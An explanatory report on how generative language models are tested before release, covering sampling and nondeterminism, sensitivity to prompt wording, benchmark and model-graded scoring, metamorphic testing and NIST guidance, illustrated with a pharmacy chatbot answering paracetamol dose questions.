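# Evaluating generative models before market release when small changes in wording change the output

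## Testing a language model before release: the basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. A developer trains it on a very large collection of documents, and other companies then use it to build products such as chatbots, search tools and coding assistants. Before any of these products goes on sale, someone has to decide, with the help of tests, whether it works well enough and fails rarely enough for its users. Tests are harder to design for language models than for most software because the same request can produce different answers on different occasions, and a slight change in wording can also change the answer. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, add that testers often have no precise statement of what they should measure, because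 developers design these systems to be open-ended.

A *prompt* is all the text a model receives, including the user's question, any hidden instructions from the product's maker, and the earlier turns of the conversation. *Release* is when someone first offers a model or product to users or puts it on the market.

### How a prompt becomes an answer

Software first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its *Glossary* that a token in these models averages about 3.5 English characters, so a seventy-character question is roughly twenty tokens. From these tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the next step, called *sampling*, the software makes what *The Non-Determinism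 of Small LLMs* (2025) calls a weighted random choice among the tokens. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters the draw. According to Real Python, a site for programmers, every score is divided by the temperature before softmax is applied. A token with score z then has probability exp(z/T), divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens. In a simplified example, a model has just written "The maximum daily dose is" and can continue only with "4", "3" or "2", which have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Changing the temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but not their scores. At a temperature of 1, "4" has a 67% chance and "2" has 9%. At 0.5, "4" has an 87% chance and "2" has less than 2%. At 2, the chances are 51% and 19%.

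At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, which should make answers repeatable. Often they aren't, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

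The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched, but the software ran more slowly. In a speed test on a smaller model, their improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes randomness by design, which comes from sampling, from randomness of implementation, which comes from the software and hardware that run the model.

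A fork at the number in a medicine dose could do harm, unlike the one over Feynman's birthplace. The machinery can cause a fork more easily when the probabilities are more evenly spread. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such disturbances have a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Testers often cannot set the temperature to 0. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that the company's service rejects any request to Claude Opus 5 that sets a temperature other than the default. An error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, shows the same restriction for a GPT-5 model. When testers run a prompt once on a model like these, they see only one of the answers it could give.

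### Repeating, rewording and changing the facts

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot for its customers, and a tester sends the chatbot the same question twenty times: "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult?" Eighteen answers give one figure and two give another. The question was identical each time, so the difference comes from sampling or from the server.

Next she asks, "How much paracetamol can a healthy adult take in one day at most?" This is a *rewording* of her previous question, with the same meaning and the same correct answer. A model's *wording sensitivity* is how much its answers, or their correctness, change when a question is reworded.

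Then she asks about an adult with severe liver disease. Most of the words are the same, but a fact has changed, so the correct answer may change too. A different figure could be right here, and the earlier figure could be dangerous. A careless test can easily mistake this for wording sensitivity. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) tested a meal-planning product, it asked in separate prompts for the same hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and a coeliac patient. The prompts look like variants of one prompt, but a product that gave the same recipe for all of them would have failed.

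It can be hard to tell a rewording from a new question. If the tester drops the word "healthy", she has arguably asked something else, but real customers will drop it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires that variants of a prompt keep the task, the content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring constant. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a language model to write rewordings and filtered out those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. Two further automatic checks removed any that seemed to ask for different information. Human annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs, and agreement that both questions asked exactly the same thing ranged from 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset. Even a strict procedure may therefore let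 a few altered questions through, which matters when the effect being studied is only a few points.

Repeating the exact same prompt gives a baseline for measuring the effect of rewording it. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) reports that the small model gpt-4o-mini, at temperature 0, gave about 24 distinct answers per 100 runs when the prompt was repeated exactly and about 57 when it was reworded. A tester who looked only at the second figure would have attributed all of the variation to wording. At temperature 0.7, nearly every answer was distinct in both conditions, so the comparison was no longer informative. The measure is crude because it counts "4 g" and "4 grams" as different answers, and the model is now old, but the reasoning behind the comparison also applies to newer models.

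A single run per prompt gives no baseline for how much outputs vary when the wording stays the same. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 34% of the variance in fluency scores to repeated sampling from the same model and 4% to the choice of prompt. For originality scores, it attributes 11% to repeated sampling and 36% to the choice of prompt.

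Testers who run the same test repeatedly also need a rule for combining the answers into one verdict. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, suggest that a strict requirement should pass only if no run breaks it, while a softer one, such as politeness, can pass if most runs meet it. Giving the correct maximum dose is a strict requirement, so a model that gets it wrong in two of twenty runs would fail.

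### The model and the product

A *model* is the trained network, and a *product* is the model plus its maker's instructions, filters, data sources, tools and interface. The pharmacy's tester was testing a product, which might have included an order to be brief, a filter for questions about self-harm and a library of medicine leaflets. Dobslaw and colleagues treat any change to the model, its settings or its instructions as creating a new system, which may behave differently on the same input.

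A company can make such changes almost without noticing. When it moves from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 by editing the model's name in its code, requests that used to run without a preliminary reasoning stage now run with one by default. Anthropic also supplies Opus 5 with filters for cybersecurity requests, and companies can choose to have refused requests automatically re-run on another model. With that option on, some customers would get their answers from a model other than the one the company thought it was testing.

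The developer, the company that trains the model, has to test it before knowing most of the ways it will be used. The company that builds a product on the model can test a narrower set of uses, under conditions closer to its customers' own. Outside evaluators check the work of both. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, addresses the technical staff of all these organisations. NIST also tests models itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a trade-press report, describes a NIST programme that keeps its test data hidden from developers and starts with models that handle images as well as text. Regulators mostly read the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use evaluations to determine whether a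 system is safe to deploy, while organisations that adopt a system want to know whether it can do particular tasks for them.

### Four kinds of test

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, so people can compare models by their scores. Multiple-choice questions work well in benchmarks because a program can check the chosen letter against an answer key. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

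Free text has no simple answer key, so in a *model-graded test* a second language model, the *model judge*, grades the answers. The judge adds its own variation to the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how sensitive judges are to the wording of their grading instructions. In a safety test with three judges, Messing found that differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result.

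In *red teaming*, people or models deliberately try to make a system fail. NIST's red teamers had instructions to make the meal planner suggest forbidden ingredients or withhold recipes it should have given. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from a government AI institute, separates red teaming from the automated evaluations it covers, although software can carry out parts of red teaming.

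*Field testing* means observing ordinary users as they work with a system in realistic conditions. NIST's field testers planned a meal around their own dietary needs, chatted for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. Such tests are rare. According to a count that Weidinger and colleagues cite, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations as of December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

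One kind of test is a poor substitute for another. NIST scored its pilot products for risk on a scale up to 10, where higher is worse. The meal planner scored 6.30 on fixed prompts, 3.39 with red teamers and 2.80 with ordinary users. A product meant to discuss television series without giving away the plot scored worse with users (4.29) than on fixed prompts (2.29). These figures are rough because there were only eight fixed prompts for the meal planner and three for the television product, and the scores from people mix expert labels with the testers' own impressions. But the differences run in the same direction for both products on the expert labels alone, so a company that had run only the fixed prompts would have formed a rather different opinion of either one.

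### What the tests are for

The pharmacy chain uses the test results to decide whether to release, restrict, delay or withdraw its chatbot. Restricting it could mean sending every question about children's doses to a pharmacist. Delaying it means postponing the launch until engineers have fixed a fault. Withdrawing it means abandoning the project before launch or taking the chatbot off the market afterwards.

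Weidinger and colleagues find that benchmark scores are already used in release criteria, purchasing guidelines and public policy. They also point to older industries, where release decisions can be revised later. Reports to a US incident database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and were followed by a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. Monitoring by the US road-safety agency contributed to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. On this view, a test before release is the first of several evaluations of a product, and whoever approves the release needs to know which problems that test could not have caught.

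The pharmacy chain faces three questions. The first is what will remain untested, and how much a sample of prompts can reveal about it, since customers will phrase the dose question in more ways than anyone can try. The second is what an experienced pharmacist would notice in the conversations beyond the number of correct answers, such as how far the chatbot acts without a person, how frankly the company describes the chatbot's limits, and whether the reasons the chatbot gives for an answer are the real ones. The third is how much of the test plan should depend on the use, given that a wrong dose can do far more harm than a spoiled television plot. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) begins to address the third question with a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own objectives.

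## Why no one can test every prompt

The pharmacy chain cannot test its chatbot on everything customers might type because there are too many possible prompts. Three other difficulties weaken the methods engineers normally use to get by with testing only a few inputs. A good answer to one prompt does not guarantee a good answer to a similar one. For many prompts, nobody has written down what a correct answer would be. And the product keeps changing after the test.

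### Counting the prompts

A customer's question about paracetamol might have ten places where the wording can vary, such as the greeting, the name of the drug and the phrase for "in one day". If each place has five common wordings (for the drug, these could be "paracetamol", "acetaminophen", "Panadol", "Tylenol" and a misspelling), the question has 5^10, or 9,765,625, versions. Running each version once, at one a second, takes about 113 days. Running each one twenty times, to see how much the answers vary by chance, takes more than six years. Someone also has to read the answers, and a pharmacist who checked one a minute for 1,700 hours a year would need about 96 years to check one answer per version.

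Most conversations have more than one turn. If the customer's follow-up question has as many versions as the opening one, there are about 95 trillion possible pairs, and running them at one a second would take three million years. In general, a conversation with t turns, n places in each turn and k wordings for each place has k^(nt) versions. Adding a second turn multiplies the 9.8 million versions of the single question by almost ten million, whereas doubling the number of wordings at every place multiplies them by 1,024.

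This count includes many combinations that no customer would write, and software can run many prompts at once, so a company might well test every likely wording of one short question. It cannot do this for conversations. Suppose that only one version in a hundred sounds natural and that the company runs a thousand prompts every second. Testing the single question would take under two minutes, but two-turn conversations would take about 110 days and three-turn conversations about 30,000 years.

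The count also covers only changes in wording and leaves out differences in the facts, such as a customer's age, weight and other medicines. Testers can't write the second turn in advance either, because what a customer types next depends on the chatbot's reply. Dobslaw and colleagues note that, for this reason, filling the gaps in a fixed template can be inadequate for testing dialogues.

### Why one prompt cannot stand in for its neighbours

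Ordinary software also has too many inputs to test them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) described a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never to show their absence". A pocket calculator also has too many inputs to test, yet it is easier to trust than a chatbot, so the number of inputs is not the whole problem.

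Engineers trust the multiplier because they can look inside it. *On the reliability of programs*, another of Dijkstra's essays, describes someone studying a mechanism's structure until they are convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". Software testers use the same idea when they sort inputs into classes and try a few from each. Suppose a shop's website gives free delivery on orders of £30 or more. The program makes one comparison, so a tester might try £29.99, £30 and £50. She doesn't need to try £51, because she can see in the code that it follows the same path as £50.

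A language model has no line of code for the maximum dose of paracetamol. Every token in the prompt can affect the model's scores, so changing "per day" to "daily" alters the calculation. The answer usually stays the same, but no one can prove that it will by inspecting the model's internal numbers. A tester can group together all the ways of asking for the maximum dose, but there is no code she can read to check whether the model handles them all alike. Dobslaw and colleagues cite research in which subtle changes to a prompt reversed a model's response, even under settings associated with high confidence. Testers have to run experiments to find out how often this happens.

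Testing by input class can miss bugs in ordinary software too. Dijkstra admitted that the reasoning behind it often becomes so long that bugs remain. His remedy was to keep the reasoning short by writing programs that people can follow. The developer of a language model can't do the same, because a training process, rather than a programmer, sets the model's billions of numbers. The shop's tester can therefore reason from the code that a result for £50 also holds for £51, whereas the pharmacy's tester has only her experience with similar prompts. That experience may be good evidence that failures are rare, but it can't rule them out.

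### Deciding what counts as a correct answer

A *test oracle* is whatever software engineers use to judge whether an output is right. For the multiplier it is arithmetic, and for a question about a healthy adult's maximum dose it is the leaflet in the packet. But if a customer on a blood thinner asks what to take for a headache after two glasses of wine, several replies would be acceptable, many more would not, and nobody has a complete list of either. The lack of a full specification to check answers against is called the *test oracle problem*.

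Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models*, attribute the difficulty to unrestricted text, because a tester has to work out what an answer means before judging whether it is correct. An answer can also be wrong in more than one way. In their example of a customer-service system, a reply fails if it is accurate but rude, or polite but false. Of the 76 benchmarks in a popular collection they examined, 74 tested correctness, one tested fairness and one tested robustness. This is only one collection, dating from early 2024, but it suggests how heavily testing had concentrated on questions with known answers.

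The taxonomy by Dobslaw and colleagues divides a test case into four parts. Applying them to the pharmacy's chatbot helps show where the missing specification causes trouble.

| Part of the test case | What the tester has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Which component, model and settings | The dose-advice instructions, on one named model at its default settings |
| Goal | The aim, broken down into properties that someone can check | Safe advice: never exceeds the maximum dose, and asks about other medicines |
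| Oracles | How to judge one run, and how to combine several | Compare the figure with the leaflet, and fail the test if any run exceeds it |
| Inputs | Which prompts, with which variations | The dose question in fifty wordings, some with typing errors |

Breaking a goal down into properties makes testing possible, but the list of properties is always incomplete. "Never exceeds the maximum dose" is easy to check. A chatbot could meet that requirement but fail to mention that the customer's cold remedy also contains paracetamol, and it would still pass if nobody had thought to put that warning on the list. Dobslaw and colleagues also found that three widely used open-source tools for running such tests, Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard, treated repeated runs of one input as separate results and had no means of combining them into a verdict.

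Some of the specification can come from the product's own instructions. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to extract checkable rules from a prompt and then write tests designed to break them. On 22 prompts and four models, its tests consistently led to more rule-breaking outputs than those from another test generator built on a language model. One prompt asks for a word's part of speech and includes the instruction "Return only the part of speech tag." Some models added an explanation of their choice, perhaps because the sentence can also mean "give the tag and not its full name". The tool is useful for finding ambiguities like this, but it checks whether an answer complies with the prompt, and a person still has to supply the correct answer for each test.

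### Checking answers against each other

*Metamorphic testing* partly avoids the oracle problem by running two related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search engine, where a search for "software" should return more results than a search for "software testing". Nobody knows the right number for either search, but if the narrower one returns more results, the search engine has a fault.

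In their notation, P(x) is the program's output for an input x, f is a change to the input, and g is the change that the tester expects in the output. The test passes if P(f(x)) = g(P(x)). For a rewording, g changes nothing, so the answers should match. CheckList, an earlier framework that Racharak and colleagues build on, calls this an invariance test. It also has directional tests, in which the output may change in only one direction. If the pharmacy's tester adds severe liver disease to the dose question, the chatbot may lower the maximum or send the customer to a doctor, but must not raise the maximum.

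Comparing a model's answers across rewordings of the same question saves a lot of work. Suppose a pharmacist confirms a chatbot's answer to a plainly worded question about a dose, and software then generates 500 rewordings and compares the doses the chatbot gives. Any dose that differs from the confirmed one is a failure, so nobody has to write 500 answer keys. The tester also no longer has to assume that those 500 prompts get the same answer, but still can't be certain about rewordings that weren't generated.

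An invariance test, which checks whether a model's answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded, can miss serious errors if no one has checked the first answer. A chatbot that gave a drug's maximum dose as 8 grams a day, twice the usual limit, would pass if it repeated that figure for every rewording. Testers also need to run each prompt several times, because two answers to the same prompt may differ by chance.

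The expected relation between two answers can also be wrong. Racharak and colleagues ask whether it would be common to find a penguin in Miami, then change "common" to "not uncommon" to test negation. Their formula requires the opposite answer, but "not uncommon" means something close to "common", so a model that correctly answered "no" both times would fail. This is a reason to inspect failures by hand before counting them as the model's mistakes. The researchers defined nine types of change and used 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions to test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now well out of date. They reported various linguistic bugs.

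### A product that changes after the test

Even a complete test would apply only to the version tested. If the pharmacy chain began its 113-day run in January, the chatbot might have a different model by the time it ended in April. Sharma and colleagues point out that companies have strong reasons to switch, since new models may be cheaper, more capable or able to run on the company's own machines. Switching models can change the results. For example, gpt-oss usually returned the bare tag in response to the part-of-speech prompt, while the older gpt-3.5 often put "Output:" in front of it. A person would barely notice the extra word, but it could stop a program that expects only the tag.

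Ordinary software also changes often, but its engineers can limit the effects of each change. Dijkstra recommended dividing programs up so that a change affects only a few isolated parts of the text. After someone edits the delivery rule on a well-built website, testers can concentrate on delivery without retesting the login page. A chatbot's hidden instructions don't divide up this way, because they form part of every prompt. If the pharmacy chain adds the sentence "Mention our own brand where possible", it changes the prompt for every question, including those about overdoses. A new tool also changes prompts when it adds text to the conversation that no tester has seen, such as the results of a stock search.

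The company can slow all this down by keeping the same version of the model for as long as its supplier offers it, and by rarely editing the instructions. It can also keep its old tests and rerun them after every change, which is called *regression testing*. Sharma and colleagues recommend using the tests that their tool generates for this. Rerunning tests shows whether prompts that used to work still do, but it is less useful for finding problems that a change has introduced elsewhere.

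### NIST's assessment of current tests

In July 2024 NIST published a Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide to the risks of systems that generate text, images and other content. Its appendix on testing before release (A.1.4) warns that the methods then available may be inadequate, that organisations may apply them unsystematically, and that they may not match the conditions in which people will use the system. For example, passing a professional licensing exam designed for humans does not prove that a system is valid or reliable in that profession. Attempts to trick a system into breaking its rules may also fail to test its reliability systematically.

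NIST adds that sensitivity to prompts and the wide variety of contexts in which people use models probably widen the gap between benchmarks and real use. This is the institute's judgement, and the appendix gives no figure for the gap. But it fits the difficulties described above, because a benchmark usually contains one wording of each question, and its designers cannot foresee all the settings in which people will ask it.

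The Profile appears to be unrevised. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page records events up to April 2026 but lists only the Profile's July 2024 release, although it also says that NIST is revising the broader framework to which the Profile belongs. NIST still did not regard the problem as solved in 2026, when it requested comments on a separate, more recent draft on benchmarks and wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

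NIST's Profile still recommends that organisations test repeatedly through the early stages of development and document the tests. It also recommends adding feedback from outside the company through small user studies, field tests and red teaming. According to NIST, field tests with large groups of users can provide estimates of how likely a harm is in real use.

### Narrowing what the product accepts

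The pharmacy chain could also limit the number of possible prompts. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an article on Dijkstra's maxim, notes an exception: if a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them can prove it correct. Suppose customers chose from menus of 40 medicines, six age groups and five health conditions instead of typing questions. That makes 1,200 combinations, and a pharmacist could check an answer to each in 20 hours. If the chatbot wrote a fresh answer every time, though, later answers could still be wrong. The company could avoid that by storing the 1,200 approved answers and showing customers those, but then it would hardly need a language model, except perhaps to draft them.

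Most products fall in between. Sharma and colleagues observe that prompts built into other software usually receive much narrower inputs than a chatbot does, and that ordinary code can filter out invalid ones first. They still describe the possible inputs as vast. The part-of-speech prompt takes only a sentence and one word from it, but the sentence can be almost anything. A form with a single free-text field, such as "other symptoms", has the same problem.

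Splitting a task into narrow steps makes each step easier to test, but each then has to be more reliable than the product as a whole. Dijkstra pointed out that if each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of roughly p^N. The same is true of a chain of prompts in which each depends on the one before. If five steps each work 98% of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole chain works about 90% of the time.

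No company can test every prompt that a free-text chatbot might receive, and a company that claims to have done so is mistaken. Incomplete testing is still informative. Dijkstra thought testing very effective at showing that bugs are present, and two wrong doses in twenty runs are reason enough to delay a launch, however many prompts remain untried. A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret, but it can still put an upper limit on the likely failure rate, provided that the prompts represent what customers will ask.

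## How much answers change when the wording changes

The more a model's answers depend on wording, the less the pharmacy chain can learn from testing one version of each question. If wording never changed the answers, the chain could ignore the other 9.8 million versions. Experiments have found effects ranging from nothing measurable to swings of more than forty points, partly because researchers have measured different things.

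### Averages, rankings and flips

Many experiments leave the question alone and vary the *template*, which is the set of instructions around it, such as "Pick the correct option" or "Answer with a letter only". If a model's accuracy under n templates is A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, with mean Ā, the standard deviation of its accuracy is

s = √[((A₁ − Ā)² + (A₂ − Ā)² + … + (Aₙ − Ā)²) / n].

Accuracies of 69%, 70% and 71% give a standard deviation of 0.8 points, while 50%, 70% and 90% give 16.3.

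Companies use benchmarks to choose between models, so researchers also check whether a ranking survives a change of template. *Spearman's rank correlation* compares two rankings of the same K models. If d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two prompt templates rank the same models. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. With four models, swapping the top two gives 0.8. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, average this correlation over every pair of templates.

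Neither measure tracks individual questions. Suppose the pharmacy's tester asks the chatbot ten questions in plain wording, then asks the same ten in the chatty style of a text message.

| Questions | Plain wording | Chatty wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right |
| 6 and 7 | Right | Wrong |
| 8 and 9 | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong |

The chatbot gets seven out of ten both times, but four of its answers flip between right and wrong. If l is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and g is the share that go from wrong to right, accuracy changes by g − l, and the share that flip is g + l. Here l and g are both 20%, so accuracy stays the same although 40% of the answers flip. Average accuracy may be enough for a manager comparing two models, but it is less useful to a customer, who asks her question once, in her own words.

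With many rewordings, researchers have to decide what counts as a flip. Faghih and colleagues compare the answer to the original wording with the majority answer across all the wordings. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, count a question as soon as one rewording changes its correctness. Their *negative drift* is the share of questions that a model gets right in the original wording and wrong in at least one rewording, and *positive drift* is the reverse. This gives a range around the reported score:

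Best = Reported + Positive drift, and Worst = Reported − Negative drift.

A worst-case score counts a question as right only if the model answers every rewording correctly, so the score can fall but not rise as testers add rewordings. If each rewording independently had a 5% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, the model would fail at least one of twenty rewordings for 64% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

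### Very large effects from formatting

Early studies found that wording could have large effects. In 2024, Sclar and others found that changes in format alone could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points on some tasks, as cited in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Mizrahi and others showed, also in 2024, that paraphrasing a task's instructions could reverse the order of models in a ranking, according to *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026).

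Testers often put a few worked examples before a benchmark question, separated by a single character such as a comma or a new line. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators and kept everything else the same. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering school and professional subjects, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A tester could put any of these models at the top of the ranking by choosing the separator. Greater size did not reduce the gap, which on a test of common sense was 29 points for the small Llama model and 40 for one nearly nine times as large.

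GPT-4o scored 79% on MMLU when "@" separated the examples and 33% when a question mark did. This gap overstates how erratic the model was. Its mean over all the separators was 69%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A score of 33% is also only 8 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPT-4o may have misunderstood the task or answered in a form that the scoring program did not recognise, and the accuracy figure alone can't show which.

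Customers don't write worked examples, but the pharmacy chain may well put some in its hidden instructions. If it does, it should test with exactly the formatting it will use after release. It could also describe the format to the model. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU rose by 14.2 points when the prompt specified which separator it used.

### Rewording the question itself

Kostić and colleagues made two reworded versions of the questions in three benchmarks and tested 23 models on them. In one version, a language model replaced words with synonyms. In the other, it kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. On MMLU, the synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and the changes in structure lowered it by 1.6.

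Some of the 7.7 points probably come from questions that the rewording damaged. In one published example, the synonym version of a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so a well-prepared student might hesitate over the new one. On SQuAD, a reading test, the researchers left the correct answers unchanged, and most models' scores fell by roughly 3 to 5 points.

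The researchers used *McNemar's test* to check whether each drop was larger than chance would explain. The test uses only the questions that flipped and compares how many went each way. In the ten-question example above, the two losses and two gains cancel, so the result would not be significant. A significant result therefore shows that a rewording made a model better or worse overall, but a model's answers can change even when the result isn't significant.

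Faghih and colleagues checked their rewordings more strictly and found smaller changes in average accuracy, typically less than five points across 13 models and four benchmarks of facts and mathematics. Yet verdicts on many individual questions changed. For up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across all wordings, and up to 47% of questions received more than one verdict. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wording and averaged 89.7% over all the wordings, but its majority answers were right 93.6% of the time. This suggests that it got many questions wrong in only a minority of their wordings.

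The 23% counts any change in verdict, not just right answers that turned wrong. Answers to the factual questions were judged correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's verdict changed on 21.8% of questions, although it got only 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority. Even if those were entirely different questions, at most 15.9% could have gained or lost a correct answer. The rest, at least 5.9% of all questions, must have moved between a wrong answer and no answer. A pharmacist would care about that difference, because a chatbot that declines to answer is much safer than one that gives a wrong dose.

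Thakur and colleagues report the widest ranges. They tested eight open models on GSM8K, MMLU and a set of harder mathematics problems, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K in the original wording. It solved 38.2% of the problems in every wording and 99.2% in at least one. The gap between the worst and best case averaged 74.7 points across all models and benchmarks.

The number of rewordings accounts for some of this gap, for the reason given earlier, but the kinds of rewording probably account for more. The researchers used 32 kinds of change, including "content removal" and "added ambiguity", and a language model, not a person, checked that the correct answer had stayed the same. Splitting a problem into smaller questions did the most damage, making 48.9% of right answers wrong. In one example, the original problem states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another,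 while the split version asks how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information, which was correct if the split version left out the 5 mm. Adding blank space, which can hardly alter a problem's meaning, still made 11.7% of right answers wrong. However, the researchers ran each wording only once, so some of those answers might also have been wrong on a second run of the original.

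They also conclude that sensitivity does not fade as models improve, because strong models lose more right answers to rewording than they gain. This is largely because a model that scores 93% can lose 93 points but gain only seven. As a share of right answers, however, Phi-4 lost less on GSM8K than the weaker Mistral-7B. At least one rewording broke 59% of Phi-4's right answers, while Mistral-7B fell from 48.4% to 2.8%, losing 94% of its right answers.

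The most useful result for planning a test is that a few rewordings reveal most of the problems that flip under the full set. One rewording, chosen at random, revealed 30% of them, five revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%.

### Medical questions

Evidence on medical questions is thinner. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reworded 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark and tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. In one illustration, rearranging the description of a 72-year-old smoker changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid on the lungs. Across the whole sample, the share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. Alkaeed describes this in the conclusion as a fall in accuracy, but a valid response can still be wrong, so the figures are poor evidence about misdiagnosis.

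The third benchmark that Kostić and colleagues used, AMEGA, is more informative. It contains 20 clinical cases written by physicians, and a model grades free-text answers against medical guidelines, out of 50 points. Substituting synonyms lowered the scores of all 23 models, but only by 0.1 to 4.0 points, and just nine of the drops were statistically significant. GPT-5-mini, one of the better models, fell from 39.6 to 37.5. The effect was much smaller than on MMLU, but it is an average, and a two-point drop could reflect a few trivial omissions or the omission of one important warning.

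### How much of the effect comes from the scoring

Hua and colleagues suspected that much of the reported sensitivity came from how researchers marked the answers. In multiple-choice tests, a scoring program often ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the options. With free text, a program may search for an expected phrase, and a simple one marks "four grams" wrong if the answer key says "4 grams". A prompt template that changes only the model's style can therefore lower its score.

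The researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with the usual rigid methods, where these existed, and with a model judge that was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also raised the average rank correlation among four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. Replacing the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same results.

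Their results on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, support this explanation. The scoring program there could recognise equivalent expressions, and it produced rankings as stable as the judge's, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for both. The judge did not fully stabilise the ranking on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, where the correlation among the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Small models tend to do badly on such questions, and if their scores are close together, tiny changes will reorder them.

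Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, which the researchers take as evidence that templates have little effect. Correctness changed for the other 27%, and a rigid scoring program can't have caused those changes because people marked the answers. On GPQA Diamond, only 52% of questions had the same verdict under every template. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 14 points, but even at the top of that range, the verdict would have changed at least once for a third of the questions.

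GPT-4.1-mini had the highest share of questions with a constant verdict, 88%, on the SimpleQA benchmark. Faghih and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on that benchmark at about 16%, so most of the questions with a constant verdict were probably answered wrongly under every wording.

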